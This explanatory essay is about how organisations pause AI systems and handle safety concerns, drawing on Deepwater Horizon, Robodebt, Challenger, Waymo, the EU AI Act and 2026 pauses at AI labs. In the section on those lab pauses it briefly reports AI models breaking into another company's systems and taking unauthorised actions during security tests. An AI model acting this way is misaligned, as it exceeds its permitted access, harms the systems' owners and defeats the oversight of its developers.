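Offshore drilling companies often give every worker "stop-work authority", the right to halt a job that looks unsafe. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, had such a policy when the rig was finishing BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010 the crew tested whether the cement had sealed the well. After they released the pressure in the drill pipe, it should have stayed at zero, but it climbed to 1,400 pounds per square inch. The people in charge accepted a mistaken explanation for the reading and continued working. The rig exploded that night, killing 11 people and injuring 17.

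Fear may have contributed. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster cited a survey of the crew from a few weeks before it, in which about 46 per cent felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. But the people discussing the test also seem to have persuaded themselves that the well was sealed, which would have left them with no reason to stop work. A rule requiring work to stop after an abnormal result until someone outside the discussion had reviewed it would have depended less on their judgement.

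The economics strongly favoured stopping. The rig cost about $1 million a day and the disaster eventually cost BP more than $60 billion, so a day's pause was worthwhile if it had even a one in 60,000 chance of preventing the blowout. Nobody on the rig could have known how much the disaster would cost, but they knew the well was behind schedule.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) treats safety culture and corporate governance as key issues in the disaster. The Board's overview of the investigation describes a culture that paid more attention to personal safety and individual workers' behaviour than to preventing major accidents. An AI deployer can make the same mistake if it counts completed training courses and typing errors while nobody watches for a fault that affects thousands of decisions.

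American regulators later required offshore operators to have stop-work programmes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) judged the rules on worker participation insufficient and examined how stop-work authority affects workers' own liability. A company that gives everybody the right to stop work can more easily blame whoever did not. The Board recommended that the government prohibit retaliation against workers who used their rights. It approved the report unanimously but later voted 3–1 to withdraw its recommendations on participation and retaliation, according to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine. A dissenting statement published by the Board argued for keeping the protection and asking Congress for new powers if the regulator lacked them.

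These cases apply only partly to AI. A car worker can see a loose part and a pilot can read the airspeed, but a claims reviewer may have only a feeling that this week's summaries look worse, which makes triggers for a pause harder to write. However, a deployer can usually switch off one function of an AI system without the danger of stopping work on a half-finished well. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not so new that safety has to start from scratch, and they list constant rush among the conditions that precede disasters.

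### A pause procedure for the insurer

The insurer should agree on triggers before anyone is under pressure. It could use a mixture of fixed signs and judgement:

- reviewers find seven or more wrong recommendations in a day's random sample of 220;
- two summaries in one shift describe the wrong patient;
- the system recommends refusing urgent treatment that the medical record plainly supports;
- a reviewer can describe some other sign that makes a serious fault at least 1 per cent likely.

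The first trigger is based on expected error rates. If 1 per cent of recommendations are normally wrong, a sample of 220 will contain seven or more errors on roughly two working days a year. If the error rate rose to 4 per cent, a sample would contain at least seven on almost four days out of five. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error; if they miss half, the insurer needs a lower trigger. Because the number is set in advance, managers can also expect about two false stops a year, so these should not surprise or annoy them.

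Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, point out that detecting a problem has limited value if nobody is authorised to pause the system. At the insurer, a reviewer who sees a trigger can pause the queue on their own, and then writes one or two sentences about what went wrong. A longer form would raise *k* and delay the pause. The software could pause the queue automatically for the fixed triggers, so no reviewer has to take responsibility for an unpopular decision.

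The insurer then needs a way to keep serving patients. If deciding a claim without the system takes ten minutes, the insurer's four reviewers can handle about 130 of the 1,200 that arrive daily. They could take urgent treatments first, while the insurer automatically pays claims below a certain value and tells other patients about the delay. The insurer would lose some money on wrongly paid claims. Without such a plan, the safety lead will feel pressure to restart within hours. Liu and colleagues add that fallback procedures have to work when time is short and the most helpful person is busy, which is a reason to practise them.

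The safety lead on duty decides when to restart a queue. The evidence for restarting should show what caused the fault and that the repaired system handles both the cases that triggered the pause and new ones. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen new recommendations and find no errors, the insurer can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. At six minutes each, the checks take 30 hours, or about a day and a half for four reviewers. The insurer can then return a tenth of the claims to the system and increase the share over several days.

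If nobody finds a fault, the safety lead still has to end the pause. The procedure could set a deadline, perhaps the end of the next working day, for the lead to either restart the system or write down what remains to be checked. Staff may pause the system more readily if they know that an unnecessary pause will not last for weeks.

Before the system restarts, the safety lead should tell the person who paused it the result and thank them. The insurer should remove the lost hours from the whole team's output targets, since colleagues who lose a bonus because of a pause can punish someone as effectively as a manager can. It should also keep a record showing that the pause did not affect the reviewer's appraisal. Liu and colleagues recommend explicit protection for people who slow the work to raise a safety concern. Without it, reviewers may be unable to use their formal authority to pause.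 If the same person repeatedly pauses the system without being able to say why, a supervisor should go through some cases with them to find out what they are seeing.

### Smaller steps than a full pause

A deployer can often remove most of the danger without stopping the system. The insurer could switch off recommendations to refuse claims but let the system keep approving them, go back to last month's version, or keep a new version in one queue for longer before extending it to the others.

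When a partial measure is available, a full pause is worthwhile only if the additional harm it prevents justifies its additional cost. Suppose that switching off refusals costs $2,000 and would prevent 80 per cent of the $2 million harm, while a full pause costs $18,000 more and would prevent the remaining $400,000. With these illustrative figures, the insurer should do nothing if the chance of a fault is below 0.125 per cent, switch off refusals if it is between 0.125 and 4.5 per cent, and pause the system if it is above 4.5 per cent.

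A limited first step also lets the reviewer act on a weak suspicion without halting everyone's work. Toyota's cord works in a similar way. But a partial measure protects people only if it covers everything the fault affects. If the system is mixing up patients' records, its approvals are unreliable too, so a measure that leaves them in place would not be enough.

### When European law requires a deployer to suspend use

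Article 26(5) of the AI Act will make some pauses compulsory. The text, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems and to suspend the use of a system when they have "reason to consider" that using it according to its instructions may present a risk. They must also tell the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

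The article sets no probability threshold, but "may" suggests that a deployer cannot wait for proof. However, "risk" has a narrower meaning here than usual. The definition comes from product safety law, where it covers potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended use, and the Act extends it to fundamental rights. A CT tool that repeatedly misses bleeds in one group of patients might meet this definition, but one wrong claim summary probably would not.

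It is less clear when an organisation has "reason to consider" something that only one of its overseers knows. A hospital could hardly rely on its managers' ignorance if it had discouraged the radiologist from telling them, but the article does not settle this. It also does not specify who inside the organisation makes the decision or what evidence justifies a restart. Because the article refers to suspending "the use of that system", a deployer that restricts only one function should get legal advice before assuming that this is enough.

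Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. The suspension duty will start with the rest of Article 26, in December 2027 at the earliest. Deployers can write the legal test into their triggers now, as a minimum. The insurer's 1 per cent threshold may well trigger a pause before the law requires one.

### Waymo's freeway pauses

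Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, paused part of its service twice in 2026. In April and May, some of its cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Curry (2026) counts 13 such incidents in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. According to a recall report filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company could find and fix the causes. On 1 June its Safety Board asked for more information, and a week later it decided on a recall, which in this case meant a software update.

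The pause was partial. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported at the time that the cars kept driving on city streets. The incidents that led to the pause were also rare. Waymo told SFist (2026) that its cars safely passed construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, and at that rate thirteen incidents in two months would be about one in 47,000. The comparison is rough because the company's figure is not limited to freeways, but pausing over such a small proportion can be reasonable when workers are standing in the road.

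The repair did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a Bay Area freeway, and the next day another appeared to try to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* quotes the department as noting that the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

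The ban forced Waymo to stop in California, but the company chose to suspend commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), Waymo continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. California will lift its restriction only when Waymo shows that its fixes work. In the spring, Waymo had apparently judged for itself that the cars were ready to return. A company's own safety committee can pause quickly and still restart on weak evidence, so an outside check may be most useful at the restart.

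### Pauses at AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some AI training in the summer of 2026 after serious incidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI stopped for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), though no regulator had ordered it to.

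Anthropic's next pause was a precaution that no incident had prompted. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the delay, from November to January, was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and that it would extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with progress in January. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to recover some of the lost time.

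| Pause in 2026 | What prompted it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's freeway rides, May | Cars in construction zones | Waymo |
| Some OpenAI training, two weeks | Breach of Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| Some Anthropic training, several weeks | Two security incidents | Anthropic |
| Waymo's freeway rides in California, November | More construction-zone incidents | State regulator |
| Waymo's freeway rides elsewhere, November | The same incidents and the California ban | Waymo |
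| Anthropic's pretraining, November to January | A higher internal standard | Anthropic |

None of these cases shows that an ordinary employee could have paused anything. A chief executive who delays a project does not expect a reprimand, so *k* is small from the start. The decision may encourage staff by showing that the company will accept a loss for safety. But it does not show whether an engineer could stop a training run at two in the morning, or what would happen to that engineer if nothing turned out to be wrong. Waymo's standing committees come somewhat closer to lasting permission to pause, though the recall report does not specify who besides the committee can stop the cars.

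Some of the new measures avoid the employee's problem. OpenAI's monitoring tools now alert its safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and pause the work automatically if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Because the wait applies every time, nobody has to sound an alarm or defend a false one. But it achieves little unless people use the 14 days to look for problems.

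Outsiders can't easily judge how much a company gives up when it announces a pause. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would be busy with the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that staff would expose such a pretence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

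### Costs, harms and rivals

The formula already accounts for the most common objection, that pauses are expensive, particularly if most of them find nothing. If an insurer finds that *C* / *H* is 40 per cent for some low-value task, its staff should not pause on a weak suspicion, and managers should tell them so. A deployer can also lower *C* by preparing a fallback or a partial measure. Investors do not always punish a pause. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of its announcement. The essay contained other news and a single morning's price is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors were alarmed.

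A pause can also hurt people. If a hospital switches off its CT tool, radiologists will miss some bleeds that the tool would have caught, and doctors who have come to rely on it may do worse than they did before they had it. Similarly, in aviation, the Flight Safety Foundation noted that about one in ten reported go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, partly because pilots seldom perform them. These harms belong in *C*, the cost of a pause. If they raised it from $20,000 to $200,000 in the earlier example, the threshold would rise from 1 to 10 per cent. That is a good reason to choose a partial measure, such as having a second radiologist read the riskiest scans while the tool stays on. The hospital still needs a procedure for pausing, because an unplanned pause is likely to do more harm than a rehearsed one.

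For frontier AI companies, the main objection to pausing is that rivals will keep going. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of such companies, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support international tools for slowing down together. A report summarised by Fudan University similarly argues that a laboratory that stops alone will fall behind without achieving its safety aims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but he still thinks developers should slow down.

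Estimates suggest that a company that pauses alone falls behind by less than it appears to, and also gains less time before AI becomes dangerous. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It found that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei, by contrast, calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is describing the delay to one training run, whereas Lifland is describing the delay to the date at which AI becomes dangerous.

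The 14-day wait could matter more. The same modelling predicts that if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the point at which AI can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and the point at which AI can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up research.

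The small numbers weaken both the claim that Anthropic has made a great sacrifice and the claim that a short pause is reckless. They do not measure what the company's staff achieve in the six weeks. Better protection against theft of the model could justify the delay even if the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. Lifland's group nonetheless wants much more than a short pause, and calls for AI research and development to be paused as soon as possible to allow time for an international agreement.

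This excuse is weaker for most deployers. A hospital that stops using a CT tool for a week is unlikely to lose its patients to a competitor, and an insurer that pauses one queue can hire temporary reviewers. If either would lose so much business in a few days that it dare not stop, it has let itself become too dependent on the system and should fix that before the next fault.

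## Responding to a concern once it has been raised

Most concerns about an AI system do not lead anyone to pause it. A radiologist who has seen a CT tool miss three bleeds in a month is more likely to email the clinical safety officer. The hospital then has to find out whether she is right, and how it responds will influence whether she or her colleagues send another email.

### From an email to a decision

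A workable procedure has six steps, and each can fail in ways that managers can look for.

| Step | What goes wrong | How that shows |
|---|---|---|
| Log the concern and acknowledge it | It stays in a supervisor's inbox | Staff remember raising problems that are missing from the log |
| Give it to an assessor with no stake in the deployment | The manager who bought the system judges complaints about it | Nearly every concern ends as "working as intended" |
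| Set a deadline | The assessor waits for perfect evidence | Old concerns stay open and drafts never become final |
| Record the decision and the reasons | Managers settle the matter in conversation | Nobody can say who decided to carry on, or why |
| Tell the person who raised it | They hear nothing, or only "thank you" | They report the same problem again, or stop reporting |
| Watch for retaliation | Punishment looks routine, such as worse shifts | Their appraisals drop, or their whole team goes quiet |

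The hospital needs two deadlines. The safety officer should decide within a day whether the suspected fault could hurt someone before the assessor has an answer. If so, the hospital can have a second radiologist read the scans that the tool scores as low risk. The assessor might then have ten working days to reach a conclusion or write down what evidence is missing and set a new date.

Suppose the tool normally misses one bleed in a hundred, and the hospital sees a hundred bleeds a month. Chance alone would produce three or more misses in about one month in twelve. Three misses could therefore be chance, but a manager who only says so has not assessed the concern. The assessor could check 300 other recent bleeds, including some from hospitals that use the same version of the tool. About three misses would be normal, while nine or more would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.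 The count should exclude the radiologist's three cases, because they prompted the check.

The written decision can be short, as long as it includes the evidence, the name of the person who decided and what would reopen the question. The radiologist should receive the same text and be able to appeal to someone more senior. She may still disagree after reading that the tool missed four bleeds in 300, but she will know that somebody checked her concern.

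For a year after an employee raises a concern, someone outside their department should compare their shifts, pay and appraisals with those from before they raised it. Managers rarely write down that they are punishing someone, so a change in these records may be the only visible sign.

### The warnings about Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed at nearly every one of these steps. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, used the scheme to claim back supposed overpayments. It was automated but used no machine learning. The law based each payment on a person's income in that fortnight, but the scheme often used a fortnightly average of the year's income in their tax records.

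A woman might claim benefits for half a year while unemployed, then find a job paying $2,000 a fortnight. Tax records would show $26,000 for the year. Averaging would put $1,000 into each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing. Unless she could produce old payslips or bank records, the department could send her a bill. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* describes the method as neither accurate nor compliant with the rules for calculating income.

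The commission was a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge. It heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 government documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), so the evidence about who knew what is unusually good.

In 2014, before the robodebt scheme began, Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, was uneasy that nobody had tested the proposal with "policy, legal or external stakeholders". Jason Ryman, a director, shared her reservations but felt time pressure to push it forward (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*).

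Lawyers at a second department, Social Services, advised late that year that averaging might not be consistent with welfare law. The inquiry heard that "definitive" legal advice showed the scheme should not proceed without changes, and that a department failed to pass this on (SBS's *Legal advice showed the robodebt scheme needed changes to proceed*). In early 2015 officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal that later went to Cabinet said it would not. Holmes found that Morrison had not asked why the advice had changed and had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects that finding.

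The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Staff also continued to raise concerns internally. In early 2017, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, about the errors she was seeing. Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer in the department, told the inquiry that he had also raised concerns that year. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023) reports that senior officials said they had questioned the scheme's legality, but that no action followed.

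The legal teams did not provide an independent check. In September 2017 lawyers at Social Services sought advice to justify averaging while others were questioning whether it was lawful. Neilson (2023) reports in *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* that Holmes called the in-house teams at both departments "compromised". In 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that the law did not allow averaging, but the department never asked the firm to finalise it.

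Human Services received advice in March 2019 that the robodebt scheme was probably unlawful. It dropped its claim against Madeleine Masterton, who had challenged her debt in court, and so avoided a ruling on income averaging. The scheme continued for months afterwards, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, nearly five years after its lawyers' first warning.

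The government had planned to apply the scheme to more than 850,000 cases and recover over $1 billion. Instead, it settled a class action in late 2020, and the settlement involved repaying about 430,000 debts worth more than $720 million, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation. The Australian Government's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, issued by the party that had since taken power, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Two mothers told the commission that their sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

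Fear and time pressure kept some people quiet, but many others spoke up. Their warnings reached people who wanted the savings or who could leave the question to another department. The unfinished legal opinion was especially convenient for officials, who could carry on because no final document contradicted them. A log of warnings, with a deadline and a named decision-maker for each, would have made it harder to carry on, though a minister determined to save money might still have overruled the warnings.

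Anyone could check income averaging by hand. Warnings about modern AI systems will often be vaguer, so a deployer needs an assessor who can investigate a suspicion that the person who raised it cannot yet prove.

### How damage to Challenger's seals became normal

Leaders can also dismiss a warning because they have heard it many times and nothing bad has happened. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after the rubber rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets let hot gas escape. Kroll and colleagues note that people in several teams at NASA and its contractors already knew the rings could fail.

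The original design assumed that gas would not damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They studied the damage, decided that enough rubber remained to be safe, and accepted the risk. Damage on later flights then looked familiar, and when it was worse, they found reasons to accept that too. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" and found that people were mostly following NASA's procedures when they accepted the damage.

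The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against flying with the booster seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any previous flight. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers after a private discussion, and the officials who gave final approval never heard about the dispute. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster compared all the earlier flights and found heat damage to the seals on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. The engineers had not presented the full comparison that night.

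Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned safely by then, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If every flight had a 4 per cent chance of disaster, 24 in a row would still succeed more than a third of the time. An AI system can process thousands of cases in a week, but those cases are reassuring only if someone would notice a failure. Suppose the example insurer's system starts leaving attachments out of its summaries. Six months without complaints would be little evidence that the system was working if few patients appeal and reviewers never open the attachments.

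Deployers can make this kind of drift visible by keeping a list of the faults they have decided to tolerate. Each entry should have an owner, a limit and an expiry date. If the insurer accepts missing attachments in 1 per cent of summaries and the rate reaches 2 per cent, someone who did not set the original limit should decide whether to raise it.

### NASA's formal dissent process

In 2003 NASA managers turned down engineers' requests for images of possible damage to the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth. The agency later added a formal dissent process to its rules for managing space programmes. Under this process, someone who disagrees with an important decision can support it anyway or ask for a formal review.

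In a formal dissent at NASA, both sides write a joint document containing the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. The dissenter learns the outcome and can appeal, ultimately to the head of the agency. Notifying the higher level matters because Thiokol's engineers had no such way to get past the managers who overruled them.

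A 2006 shuttle launch gives some idea of how recorded dissent can work. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against flying Discovery until engineers had redesigned part of the foam on its fuel tank, and both put their objections on record. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, which is weak evidence about who had judged the risk correctly. But this time the person responsible knew about the objections and explained publicly why he was going ahead.

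The process depends on people who are willing to sign their names. An overseer on a temporary contract may need an anonymous channel, even though anonymity makes it harder to ask follow-up questions.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

A manager who hears no objections might ask someone to play devil's advocate. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that included a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone was assigned to disagree, using three versions of the devil's advocate role. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three.

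In a related experiment by Nemeth and other colleagues, people who heard a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the view they already held, perhaps because the exercise let them feel they had considered the other side. These experiments used short discussions about artificial problems and measured people's ideas, not whether a real organisation made safer decisions. An assigned critic may still be better than none, as Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy produced better decisions than simply following an expert's recommendation.

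The hospital should therefore invite the radiologist to the meeting about her email instead of asking a colleague to imagine her objections. Kroll and colleagues recommend that organisations make room for "curmudgeons", meaning relentlessly critical thinkers, and give people incentives to play that part. Rewarding these critics for the quality of their evidence would be safer than rewarding them for the number of objections, which may gradually lead a sincere critic to object only because the role requires it.

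### Error, habit and recklessness

Sometimes an investigation finds that an overseer made the mistake. Many hospitals and airlines handle staff mistakes with an approach called just culture, associated with the engineer and lawyer David Marx. It distinguishes between honest error, risky habit and recklessness. The employer's response depends on what the person knew and chose to do, regardless of how much harm followed.

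A claims reviewer who reads the file carefully and clicks the wrong button has made an honest error. The insurer should correct the decision and look at the screen layout. A reviewer who has stopped opening medical records because everyone is behind schedule has a risky habit. The insurer should coach the reviewer and also change the workload that encouraged the habit. A reviewer who has time to read the files, knows that unread refusals have harmed patients and keeps signing them anyway is reckless, and discipline is fair.

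The psychologist James Reason popularised the substitution test, which checks whether other people with the same training would probably have done the same in the same situation. The insurer can give the file to three reviewers without telling them what happened to the patient. If two of them make the same mistake, punishing the original reviewer will not prevent the next mistake. Hiding the outcome matters because *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) found that people judged the same decision more harshly when it turned out badly.

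One objection is that avoiding blame lets leaders escape responsibility. A chief executive could call a disaster a "system failure" even though it resulted largely from their own decisions. This is a fair criticism of organisations that investigate only front-line staff, but the same test can apply to leaders. A manager who set an impossible target without realising it may have made an honest error, but keeping the target after receiving a calculation that showed it was impossible is much harder to excuse.

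Recklessness is hard to prove if nobody can show what a leader knew, which is another reason to log concerns and the replies to them. Such records eventually mattered in Australia, where the Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times over Robodebt. Officials who had left government by then could no longer be demoted or fined, which shows that a late investigation can establish responsibility but have little effect on the people at the top.

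### Reporting channels at AI companies

AI companies have set up some formal channels for concerns. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise not to criticise it or risk losing their vested shares. The company dropped those terms, and in October it published a Raising Concerns Policy with an anonymous hotline. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from the same month, which set out its safety commitments, let staff anonymously report breaches to the executive responsible for the policy. Anthropic also promised a route to the board for complaints about that executive.

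Few companies had described an independent person or team to check such decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 companies' published safety frameworks and found that only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and that seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The frameworks often left unclear who had the final say or a veto. Companies may do more or less in practice than they publish.

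Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches suits an engineer who thinks the company has skipped a required test, but not one who thinks the required tests are too weak or that nobody should be building the next model. A safety officer can investigate a skipped test, but only the chief executive and the board can respond properly to an objection to the company's strategy.

### Two resignations in 2026

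Jacob Coxon's objection was about strategy. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of focusing more on beating each other than on acting responsibly. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns*, 2026). The combination of this competition and models that were becoming harder to monitor led him to resign, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

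Some colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). In the fuller text quoted by Newport, a technology commentator, Hubinger also said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", though it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The company had issued no response when The Next Web published *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Anthropic's chief executive later called for the industry to slow down and delayed the training of the company's next model, but neither step was a direct answer to Coxon.

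David Robinson left OpenAI about a month later, after three and a half years there in which he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, but argued that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026) and that this was becoming too dangerous. He wanted AI companies to copy the backup systems and slow planning of nuclear plants, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He also told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that OpenAI's "culture is broken".

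Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI replied by saying it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of these measures are technical controls, while Robinson's complaint was about the pace of work and the care people took. A better response would have explained who can delay a launch when staff need more time. But OpenAI also shelved the launch that week of an Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests, so its internal checks could sometimes stop a release.

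A public resignation is evidence of a poor culture, but usually not strong evidence. Suppose a large AI company with a healthy culture has a 40 per cent chance of such a resignation in a given year, and one with a poor culture has an 80 per cent chance. Someone who initially thought the two cultures equally likely should raise the probability of a poor culture to about 67 per cent after one resignation. Several resignations would be stronger evidence, unless one had inspired the others. Fortune (2026) describes Coxon's case as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at frontier companies since 2023.

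A resignation statement is most useful when it describes a specific warning, who received it and what they did, because others can confirm or dispute those details more easily than a general account of the mood. An absence of resignations proves little, since leaving can be expensive. Axios reported that Coxon gave up his equity to leave.

Hubinger, a senior employee who publicly gives a 10 per cent chance of human extinction in his reply, does not seem afraid to speak, although junior staff may have less freedom. Coxon himself described colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as they could. They sound more resigned than afraid, and a promise not to punish anyone for speaking up would do little to change that.

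### Whether to stay or leave

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that the companies' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also warns about motivated reasoning, writing that he played down the risks of his own research for years because he wanted to continue work he loved. Someone whose salary and friendships depend on an AI company may find it similarly hard to judge whether staying does any good.

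Researchers who leave can speak more freely, stop contributing to the AI race and work for a regulator or a non-profit. Bengio has an interest here, because he founded one such non-profit, LawZero, and wants these researchers to join organisations like it. That interest is relevant when weighing his argument, but does not make it wrong.

He also concedes that there are real reasons to stay, particularly access to information and resources that the public lacks. An employee may see a dangerous test result months before an outsider does. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives an organisation of its strongest critics. If the hundred most worried researchers left an AI company, it might replace them with less worried ones.

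Whether to stay at the company depends mainly on how much influence the person has. They could list the last three serious concerns they raised and what changed as a result. A researcher whose objections have delayed a release has a good reason to stay. If they can't name any change in two years, they are mostly contributing technical work, and the decision then depends on whether that work makes AI safer or helps the company move faster. It would be sensible to ask a friend outside the company to look at the list too.

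Employers should have someone outside the management line ask each departing overseer which concerns they raised and what happened to those concerns. Macdonald describes anonymous Australian public servants who felt silenced over Robodebt, some of whom left the service. A Royal Commission heard from them years too late to prevent the harm.

### Whistleblower law in California, the United States and the EU

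Legal protection for people who report problems with AI depends on where they work and what they report.

| Law | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Staff at frontier AI developers who work on serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act |
| California's general whistleblower law | In force | Employees in any industry who reasonably believe they are reporting illegal conduct |
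| US federal laws on securities, workplace safety and other subjects | In force | Reports of particular kinds of misconduct, with no general protection for AI safety concerns |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill, introduced in Congress in May 2025 | Would protect AI workers who report violations of federal law or a failure to respond to a serious danger from AI |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force, and extended to breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026 | Workers who report breaches of many areas of EU law |

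Two of these laws also regulate how employers respond. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. The EU directive requires organisations with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Those limits suit a complicated legal complaint, but three months is far too long to wait for an answer about missed bleeds.

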